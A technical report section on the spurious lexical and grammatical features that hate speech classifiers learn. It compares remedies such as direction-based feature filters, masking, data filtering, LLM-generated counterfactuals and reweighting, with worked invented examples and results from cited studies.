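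### A filter based on direction

To filter linguistic categories, a developer could run the same tagger on several labelled datasets from different sources, check a sample of its output in each class, and calculate each category's likelihood ratio in each dataset. The developer would keep a category only if its ratio was above 1 in all of them or below 1 in all of them.

Direction is a better criterion than size because the size of a ratio depends on what the non-hateful posts are about. But a consistent direction is weak evidence when there are few datasets. A category with no connection to the label has a 50% chance of leaning the same way in two datasets and a 12.5% chance in four. With 18 categories, the number that occurred in HatEval, about two would pass on four datasets by chance. Using six datasets would reduce this to about one false pass every two times the filter is run. The filter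 should therefore also require a minimum average ratio, such as 1.2 in either direction, and treat a category as undecided if it is too rare in some of the datasets.

Zhang's Reddit data roughly shows how strict such a filter would be. Plurals, measured against singular nouns, leaned towards hatred in five of the six countries, and verb particles did in four. Neither would pass if all six countries had to agree. If five were enough, plurals would pass, but so would 22% of categories with no connection to the label.

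The following likelihood ratios are invented, and so are their causes. They show two cases that the filter gets right and two that it gets wrong:

| Category | Dataset A | B | C | D | Filter | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiners of quantity | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.2 | Keeps | People generalise about groups |
| Verb-particle constructions | 1.8 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.8 | Drops | A search term used for A |
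| Leaving out "is" | 1.9 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 1.7 | Keeps | Annotators misjudge a dialect |
| Multiword insults for one group | 0.9 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | Drops | Only B covers that group |

The 97% rule might give the opposite result for the first two. Determiners of quantity are few and frequent, so their overlap within a dataset will usually be high, while verb-particle constructions include many rarer expressions.

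Overlap would still be useful if the developer measured it between datasets. A category can lean towards hatred in every dataset, but because of "all the" in one and "a lot" in another. A classifier that learned "all the" from the first dataset would gain little from it on the second, even though the category's ratio was stable. The developer could check what share of a category's occurrences belongs to expressions that lean the same way in the other datasets. Low overlap would then be a warning, whereas under the 97% rule it is a reason to keep the category.

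### Errors that the filter would miss

The dialect example is the most serious failure because the filter would accept a biased feature as reliable. Davidson and colleagues found the same racial bias in classifiers trained on different datasets, so requiring datasets to agree does not protect against it. The filter would also accept the ending "-s", which Ramponi and Tonelli classed as spurious.

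The insults in the last row correspond to "ambitious" in film reviews. To avoid losing them, the developer could compare only datasets that cover the same target group and leave the category undecided if there are too few such datasets. Wang and colleagues' synonym test could be a second check, but it is hard to apply to grammar because few constructions have an exact substitute.

The filter would also drop negation if its ratio was close to 1 or varied between datasets, even though the meaning of many posts depends on negation. The filter is suited to choosing which categories should count as evidence on their own, but not to deciding which words to keep in the classifier's input.

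Differences in labelling can produce false reversals. Zhang and colleagues tested classifiers trained on PersonaHate on four benchmarks, including two that separate hate speech from offensive language and one that rates severity. Merging the labels makes the datasets look more alike, but *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026), which combines sixteen datasets, warns that merging puts different kinds of content into one class and can distort comparisons. A verb-particle construction common in swearing might lean towards the hateful class in a merged dataset and away from it in one with a strict definition. That reversal would come from the different definitions, not necessarily from a flaw in either dataset.

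Developers with only one dataset can instead examine how training changes a model's representation of a word, as Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023) did in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*. They selected comments so that every one containing "people" was toxic. Before training, the words closest to "people" in the model included "women" and "citizens". Afterwards they included "stupidity" and "idiots". Their score for how much the toxicity of a word's neighbours had changed was 28.7 for "people" after training on the manipulated data and 2.8 after training on a random sample.

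This could reveal false signals that every available dataset shares, since it compares a model with its own earlier state. But a newly coined slur would probably move towards toxic words too, and that movement would be correct. The score also relies on a reference model that Chew and colleagues trained on the random sample, and a developer with only biased data wouldn't have such a model. It applies to single words, so a category would need a score for each of its expressions.

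Any of these filters needs a test on data not used to select the categories. With the four datasets from 2022, a developer could choose categories using three, train one classifier with marks for all categories and another with marks for only the selected ones, and test both on the fourth. Repeating this with each dataset held out in turn would show whether selection improves transfer. The developer would need a tagger to identify the categories and would have to decide whether merely offensive tweets count as hateful.

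## Removing, masking and rebalancing the training text

A classifier such as BERT processes the whole post, including words from any category dropped from a feature list. Even a logistic regression that receives only the remaining features may recover some of the lost signal from those that tend to occur in the same posts as the dropped category.

Developers have to change a classifier's training to stop it from using a feature. They can edit the training posts, select among them, add new ones or weight some more heavily. These changes can greatly reduce false positives on posts that mention minority groups. There is much less evidence that they stop classifiers from relying on grammatical features.

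### Deleting and masking words

Ramponi and Tonelli's annotators judged 122 word pieces spurious, 40 of which referred to identities. In one experiment, Ramponi and Tonelli deleted these pieces from the training posts, and in another they masked them by replacing each one with the same placeholder. They didn't edit the test posts. They fine-tuned BERT on posts from one platform at a time and tested it on posts from all four.

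Suppose a hateful training post reads "Muslims ruin everything". Deleting the first word leaves "ruin everything", so the classifier learns to associate the hateful label with two words that also occur in complaints about the weather. Masking replaces "Muslims" with a placeholder, and the classifier can learn to associate the label partly with that placeholder, which never appears in real posts.

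The table shows the results for a classifier trained on Twitter and tested on Stormfront, and the averages across all 12 pairs of different platforms. The false positive rates cover only harmless posts that mention one of the identity terms.

| Change to the training posts | Twitter to Stormfront: macro-F1 | False positive rate | 12 pairs: macro-F1 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7 | 40.2% | 64.0 | 23.6% |
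| Identity terms deleted | 67.0 | 21.7% | 62.6 | 17.2% |
| Identity terms masked | 63.1 | 11.6% | 62.0 | 11.8% |
| Other spurious pieces deleted | 65.8 | 54.2% | 63.9 | 25.6% |
| Other spurious pieces masked | 67.1 | 36.9% | 63.9 | 23.2% |

Masking identity terms lowered the false positive rate in all 12 pairs, but it also lowered macro-F1 in 11 of them. Between Twitter and Stormfront, deleting the terms seems to be the better trade-off, since it nearly halved false positives and lowered macro-F1 by less than one point.

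Deleting the other spurious pieces raised the false positive rate in six pairs and lowered it in six, and all the large rises were in classifiers trained on Twitter. The large rises may have occurred because the identity terms were still in the text. If a developer deletes "illegal" from hateful posts about "illegal immigrants", "immigrants" becomes a stronger signal. Masking the same pieces didn't cause the large rises, which fits this explanation.

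The list included the plural endings "-s" and "-es", but also words such as "genocide", "crime" and "murdered". The jump to 54.2% therefore shows the risk of deleting a mixed list of words, but we can't infer from it what deleting only the plural endings would do.

### Why grammar is harder to mask

Most group names are separate words, so a list can find them, but grammar is spread across the sentence. In "All the immigrants are thieves", both nouns and the verb are plural, so masking "all the" still leaves a generalisation about a group. Masking the ending "-s" misses common plurals such as "women" and "blacks", which BERT keeps as single tokens. Masking the whole noun hides the target group as well as the grammar.

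Masking can also remove words that the classifier needs. If a developer masks "not", a harmless training post might read "immigrants are BLANK criminals". From enough such posts, the model could learn that the placeholder reverses the meaning, but real posts contain "not" instead, so the model would have to rely on what it learned about "not" before fine-tuning. If the same placeholder also replaced "all the", the model couldn't even learn the reversal reliably.

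Rewriting is a better option for some constructions. In the invented corpus, 240 of the 4,000 hateful posts (6%) contain a construction that appears in 2% of the non-hateful posts. If it were a verb-particle construction, the developer could replace "throw out" with "expel", or make similar substitutions, in 160 of the hateful posts. That would lower the hateful rate to 2% without removing any posts, but somebody would have to check that each rewritten post still deserved the same label. Negation has no equivalent that the developer could substitute in this way.

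Zhao and colleagues alter the model's internal representation of a post instead of its text. Their system converts each post into separate codes for the writer's motive, the target, the style and the platform. During training, it switches the style code between explicit and implicit and penalizes the classifier for changing its prediction. When trained on explicit hate and tested on implicit hate, the system had an average macro-F1 of 0.815 across four datasets.

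The results don't clearly show which parts of the system matter. In one test, removing the penalty lowered F1 from 0.99 to 0.75. Removing another component, which discourages the codes from carrying information about the platform, lowered it to 0.86, but removing that component together with four others lowered it only to 0.94. The style code covers much more than grammar, so to apply the method to a particular grammatical construction, a developer could use a tagger to record which posts contain it and give that information its own code.

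### Keeping only the ambiguous posts

Developers can also leave the text unchanged and train on fewer posts. Swabha Swayamdipta and colleagues reported in 2020 that training on only the most ambiguous examples helped models handle unfamiliar data in tasks such as commonsense reasoning. An example is ambiguous if the probability the model assigns to its label fluctuates during training. Ramponi and Tonelli applied this method to hate speech by training a classifier once, keeping the most ambiguous third of the posts and training a new classifier on those.

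Macro-F1 improved in only two of the 12 pairs of platforms. The false positive rate on posts mentioning identities fell in five pairs and rose in seven. Classifiers trained on Gab had a lower rate on every other platform, while those trained on Twitter had a higher one. Between Twitter and Stormfront, the rate rose from 40.2% to 48.0% with half of the posts kept, 53.0% with a third and 59.8% with a quarter.

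Ramponi and Tonelli conclude that hate speech detection needs more targeted methods than automatic filtering. One reason could be that filtering discards easy posts that are useful. If a model always classifies friendly mentions of Muslims correctly, filtering removes them, along with the evidence that the word "Muslims" can appear in harmless posts. The ambiguous posts that remain may also include many that annotators labelled wrongly. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

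Filtering can work better elsewhere. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) cites research in which filtering out biased examples beat reweighting on some challenge sets but left less training data.

### Adding harmless posts

Adding posts avoids this loss of data. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2018), Lucas Dixon and colleagues added non-toxic examples to better balance the training data for a toxic comment classifier. They also built a synthetic test set for bias, which researchers still use. *Reinforcement Learning for Neural Model Editing* (2026) uses it to measure bias in a model that associates words such as "black" with toxicity. Its method edits the trained model directly, and the editing program's reward depends partly on accuracy on this test set, so a good score could mean that the program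 has adapted to the test sentences.

The number of posts needed is often small. In the invented corpus, the construction occurs in 120 of the 6,000 non-hateful posts. To bring the non-hateful rate up to the hateful rate of 6%, a developer would have to add $x$ harmless posts with the construction, where

$$\frac{120 + x}{6{,}000 + x} = 0.06$$

The developer would need about 255 posts that contain the construction. If it appears in hateful and harmless posts at the same rates on the platform as in the corpus, and 0.7% of posts on the platform are hateful, searching about 12,600 random posts would find that many. Only about 2% of the posts found would be hateful, so the developer could label them all harmless and introduce about five errors.

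The added posts should come from the same platform and period as the rest. Otherwise, the classifier can learn to treat features of their source as signs that a post is harmless. The added posts also bring in other words and constructions, which can create new imbalances.

### Counterfactual posts from a language model

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-3 write the additional posts. For identity terms, they asked it for 20 non-hateful sentences containing a word such as "Jews". For grammar patterns with a relative spuriousness above 0.2, they gave it a post and asked for a paraphrase without the pattern. In one example, they asked it to avoid "Trump is" when rewording a sentence that called Trump the face of corporate greed.

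GPT-3 didn't always produce a sentence with the intended label, so classifiers trained on the different datasets voted on each one. This left 250 to 1,072 sentences per dataset. The two smallest datasets ended up with more generated sentences than real training posts. The vote is also partly circular, because a classifier that wrongly associates "Jews" with hatred may reject harmless sentences about Jews, which are the ones most needed to correct that association.

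Zhang and colleagues added the counterfactual sentences to the training data of a BERT model that learned from all nine datasets at once. Average macro-F1 rose from 83.95 to 86.41. Most of the gain came from ETHOS, where the score rose from 76.4 to 90.8. The other eight datasets gained only about one point on average. Deleting spurious words instead raised the nine-dataset average to 85.33 and the ETHOS score to 89.7, so most of the improvement on ETHOS didn't require counterfactuals.

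The gain looked larger on a separate challenge set, where macro-F1 rose from 82.5 to 88.5. But GPT-3 also wrote the non-hateful half of that set, while the hateful half came from an existing dataset. The classifier had trained on hundreds of non-hateful sentences by GPT-3, so it may have learned to treat GPT-3's style as a sign that a sentence isn't hateful. The set also has only 150 sentences, so a six-point gain is about nine more correct answers. The one-point average gain on real posts is more trustworthy.

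Zhang and colleagues describe the vote as a check that the generated sentences are non-hateful. If this check also applied to the grammar paraphrases, the method added non-hateful posts without the grammatical construction, which would make the construction a stronger sign of hatred. In the invented corpus, adding 500 such posts would lower the construction's non-hateful rate from 2% to 1.85% and raise its likelihood ratio from 3 to 3.25. To lower the ratio, a developer has to add non-hateful posts with the construction or hateful posts without it. Zhang and colleagues report one combined result for identity terms and grammar, so we can't tell whether the paraphrases helped.

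*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) describes a method that adds training examples for classifying pairs of sentences. The method finds the word pairs most strongly linked to a label. A language model then makes small edits that change an example's label but keep the word pair, until the pair occurs about equally often with each label. In hate speech data, "All the immigrants here are thieves" could become "All the immigrants here are students". The method also balances old and new examples during training so that the classifier doesn't forget the original task.

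*CoBA* (2025) aims to correct several biases at once. It uses a language model to break a text into short statements of who did what to whom, which gives it more freedom than a minimal edit that only reverses the label. This could help with grammar, since a new sentence can express the same statement in a different construction, but it also lets more of the generator's style into the data.

### Giving posts different weights

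Reweighting needs no new text. It makes some posts count for more during training, so that a feature and the label become independent. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, study the standard formula. For a post with feature value $s$ and label $c$, the weight is

$$w = \frac{P(s) \times P(c)}{P(s \text{ and } c)}$$

Each post's weight is how common its combination of feature and label would be if the two were independent, divided by how common that combination is in the data. In the invented corpus, independence would give 144 hateful posts with the construction, but there are 240, so each gets a weight of 144/240, or 0.6.

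| | With the construction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 240 posts, weight 0.60 | 3,760 posts, weight 1.03 |
| Non-hateful | 120 posts, weight 1.80 | 5,880 posts, weight 0.98 |

After weighting, the construction's rate is 3.6% in both classes, so its likelihood ratio is 1. The hateful share of the whole corpus is still 40%.

Reweighting can harm a small group. Ionescu and colleagues simulated 3,000 datasets with two groups of people and an event, such as an illness, that a classifier had to predict. When the group with more cases was also a minority, reweighting raised the classifier's miss rate for that group by six percentage points, while overall accuracy hardly changed. The gap between the two groups' miss rates shrank, but about three-quarters of the narrowing came from missing more of the minority's cases.

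The simulated data contained no text, but the same could happen with hate speech. If a minority really does attract more abuse, posts mentioning it will be hateful more often, and reweighting would make the classifier underestimate that abuse. The simulated labels were also correct. In real data, if annotators have wrongly labelled harmless posts about a group as hateful, reweighting could partly undo their mistake.

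Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, tested a related method on real comments from Civil Comments, a large collection labelled for toxicity. The method weighted comments so that each combination of identity and label had roughly equal influence, with a limit on how much one comment could count. One measure was how often the classifier scored a toxic comment that mentioned no identity higher than a harmless comment that mentioned one. For comments mentioning gay people, this rose from 80% to 92%, and it also rose for the other seven identities.

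But the classifier also gave 3.8% of harmless comments mentioning white people a toxicity score above 0.99, while the ordinary classifier scored none of them that high. A platform that automatically removed only the highest-scoring comments would therefore have done better with the ordinary classifier. At a threshold of 0.5, the gap in error rates between comments about Black people and comments mentioning no identity grew from 16.7 to 22.8 percentage points, although the test set had only 146 comments about Black people.

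Ravuru and Srivastava retrained only the last layer of a toxicity classifier, using a balanced set of comments. To build this set, they selected equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments with and without each pattern that the model relied on, then combined the selections. They measured worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy for any combination of identity and label. For BERT, it rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%.

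Worst-group accuracy reached only 64.8% when the patterns were instead the ten words with the highest PMI. All ten were insults, so the retraining balanced evidence that the classifier should use and left the names of groups unbalanced. For RoBERTa, the selections used all ten patterns that Ravuru and Srivastava had found, including derogatory language. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 55.7% to 72.1%, but balancing derogatory language could make a classifier worse at recognising plain insults.

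No method was best on every task. Retraining the last layer worked best on toxic comments but didn't help on pairs of sentences. There, combining product of experts with reweighting improved BERT's accuracy on a difficult test by 12.6 percentage points. Product of experts trains a small model on the suspect features alone, so that the main model learns little from examples whose labels those features already predict.

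### Balancing one construction can unbalance another

All these methods need a list of features to balance, and balancing one can unbalance others. Suppose a dataset has 100 hateful and 100 non-hateful posts. "All the" occurs in 40 of the hateful posts and 25 of the non-hateful ones. Verb-particle constructions occur in 20 posts of each class, so they carry no information about the label. The two often occur together in hateful slogans such as "throw out all the immigrants", so 16 hateful posts contain both, but only five non-hateful posts do.

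To balance "all the", a developer deletes half of the hateful posts that contain it, chosen at random. "All the" then occurs in 20 of the remaining 80 hateful posts, or 25%, which matches the other class. But about eight of the deleted posts also contained a verb-particle construction. Only 12 of the 80 hateful posts now have one, so verb-particle constructions have become a sign that a post is not hateful. The developer can correct this by deleting six non-hateful posts that contain them.

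| Rate in hateful / non-hateful posts | At first | "All the" balanced | Both balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| "All the" | 40% / 25% | 25% / 25% | 25% / 25% |
| Verb-particle constructions | 20% / 20% | 15% / 20% | 15% / 15% |
| Both in the same post | 16% / 5% | 10% / 5% | 10% / 4% |

Each construction is now balanced, but a post that contains both is still about 2.7 times as common in the hateful class. Balancing the combination too would require matching the rates of posts with both constructions, only the first, only the second, and neither. Twenty categories have more than a million possible combinations, far more than most datasets have posts. Ravuru and Srivastava balance each pattern separately and then combine the selections, so the combined set may not be balanced on any single pattern.

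A developer may not want to balance the combination anyway, because "throw out all the" can be good evidence of hatred. Schwartz and Stanovsky show with a logical function how balancing combinations destroys such evidence. The same happens with these four posts:

| Post | Label |
|---|---|
| Immigrants are welcome | Non-hateful |
| Immigrants are not welcome | Hateful |
| Immigrants are criminals | Hateful |
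| Immigrants are not criminals | Non-hateful |

No single word predicts the label, but a classifier can learn it from combinations of words. Balancing the combinations too would require adding a copy of each of the four sentences with the opposite label, including a non-hateful copy of "Immigrants are not welcome". Every sentence would then have both labels, and the classifier could not learn to tell hateful sentences from non-hateful ones.

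Schwartz and Stanovsky also describe an arms race between dataset makers and model developers. The makers of SWAG, a test of commonsense reasoning, removed examples that a model could solve easily. The best score was 59% at first, but a newer model soon reached 86%. Dataset makers then used stronger filters, and newer models solved those datasets too. A perfect filter would remove every pattern that a model could use, including the meaning of the text.

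This argument rules out balancing every feature, but a developer can still balance a few that are known to cause harm. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing can remove some spurious correlations and improve performance on new data. They also make an exception for social biases, agreeing that a model shouldn't learn the default association there. That exception covers group names and, by the same reasoning, should cover the grammar of a dialect, though it doesn't obviously cover "all the" or plural nouns.

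Rebalancing can fail even when the list of features to balance is short. *When More is Less* (2023) combined medical data from pairs of hospitals and balanced how common a disease was in each. This often helped, but not always, partly because balancing meant discarding data. It helped more consistently when the size of the dataset was kept fixed. For a rare construction, adding or rewriting posts is therefore likely to be safer than deleting them.

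As alternatives to balancing, Schwartz and Stanovsky suggest training on richer contexts (such as negation and sarcasm), training on far fewer examples, and letting models abstain when they are unsure. Prompted language models now make it practical to use far fewer examples, but some of them still treat groups differently when HateCheck changes only the group named in a sentence.

Letting a classifier abstain when it is unsure doesn't catch the errors it makes confidently. In Surana's results, when the ordinary classifier could skip the 30% of comments it was least sure about, its overall error rate fell from 5.35% to 0.75%. But its error rate on comments mentioning white people stayed at 14% or more, however many comments it skipped.

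### Fewer false positives and more missed abuse

These methods can reduce false positives on posts about a group by making the classifier less likely to label any post about that group hateful, but it then misses more of the abuse aimed at the same people. Surana measured how often the classifier scored a toxic comment that mentioned an identity above a harmless comment that mentioned none. For comments mentioning women, reweighting lowered this rate from 95% to 85%. With product of experts, Ravuru and Srivastava's patterns gave higher accuracy than patterns chosen by PMI on harmless comments about each of the eight identities, but lower accuracy on toxic comments about each of them.

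How much masking appears to hurt a classifier depends on the test data. Hateful posts on Stormfront often name the groups they attack, so a classifier scores higher there if it treats the names as evidence of hate, and masking them lowers its score. Ramponi and Tonelli argue that the lower score is closer to what a fair classifier can achieve. On a platform where most people who mention a group do so harmlessly, masking could do more good than harm. At the rates in the Twitter-to-Stormfront test, a classifier would wrongly flag about 4,000 of 10,000 harmless posts that mention identities, compared with 1,200 if it were trained with masking. To judge whether masking is worthwhile, a moderator would also need to know what share of hateful posts each version catches, which Ramponi and Tonelli's tables don't give.

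Raising a classifier's threshold can also reduce false positives, with no change to the training data. A fairer test of masking would therefore adjust both classifiers' thresholds until they caught the same share of hateful posts, and then compare their false positives. Surana set a separate threshold for each identity on the ordinary classifier. The gap in error rates for comments about white people hardly changed, from 19.9 to 19.7 percentage points, and the gap for comments about Muslims grew from 9.3 to 11.2. The harmless comments that caused these gaps scored as high as toxic ones, so no threshold could separate them.

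### Documenting a dataset's false signals

Because the right correction depends on the platform and the purpose, dataset makers can help by publishing what they know about the imbalances. Ramponi and Tonelli propose an "artifacts statement" to accompany each dataset. The statement lists at least the ten word pieces most strongly associated with each class of interest, defines that class, and explains how the makers calculated the associations and prepared the text. Ramponi and Tonelli also released code that produces the list.

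How the data is prepared can change the results. Ramponi and Tonelli removed 10,911 duplicates from the Founta tweets, some of which had more than 100 copies. Many duplicates differed only in their web addresses, so a search for exact copies would have missed them unless the addresses had first been replaced with a standard marker. If the duplicates had been left in, a phrase from one automated account could easily have entered the top ten.

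A list of word pieces would miss "all the", "is" and most other constructions. For each grammatical category, the statement could give the rate per post and per thousand words in both classes, the likelihood ratio, the number of authors who used the category, and the tagger's error rate in each class. It should also include categories with a likelihood ratio close to 1, because another developer may merge the dataset with one in which those categories are uneven.
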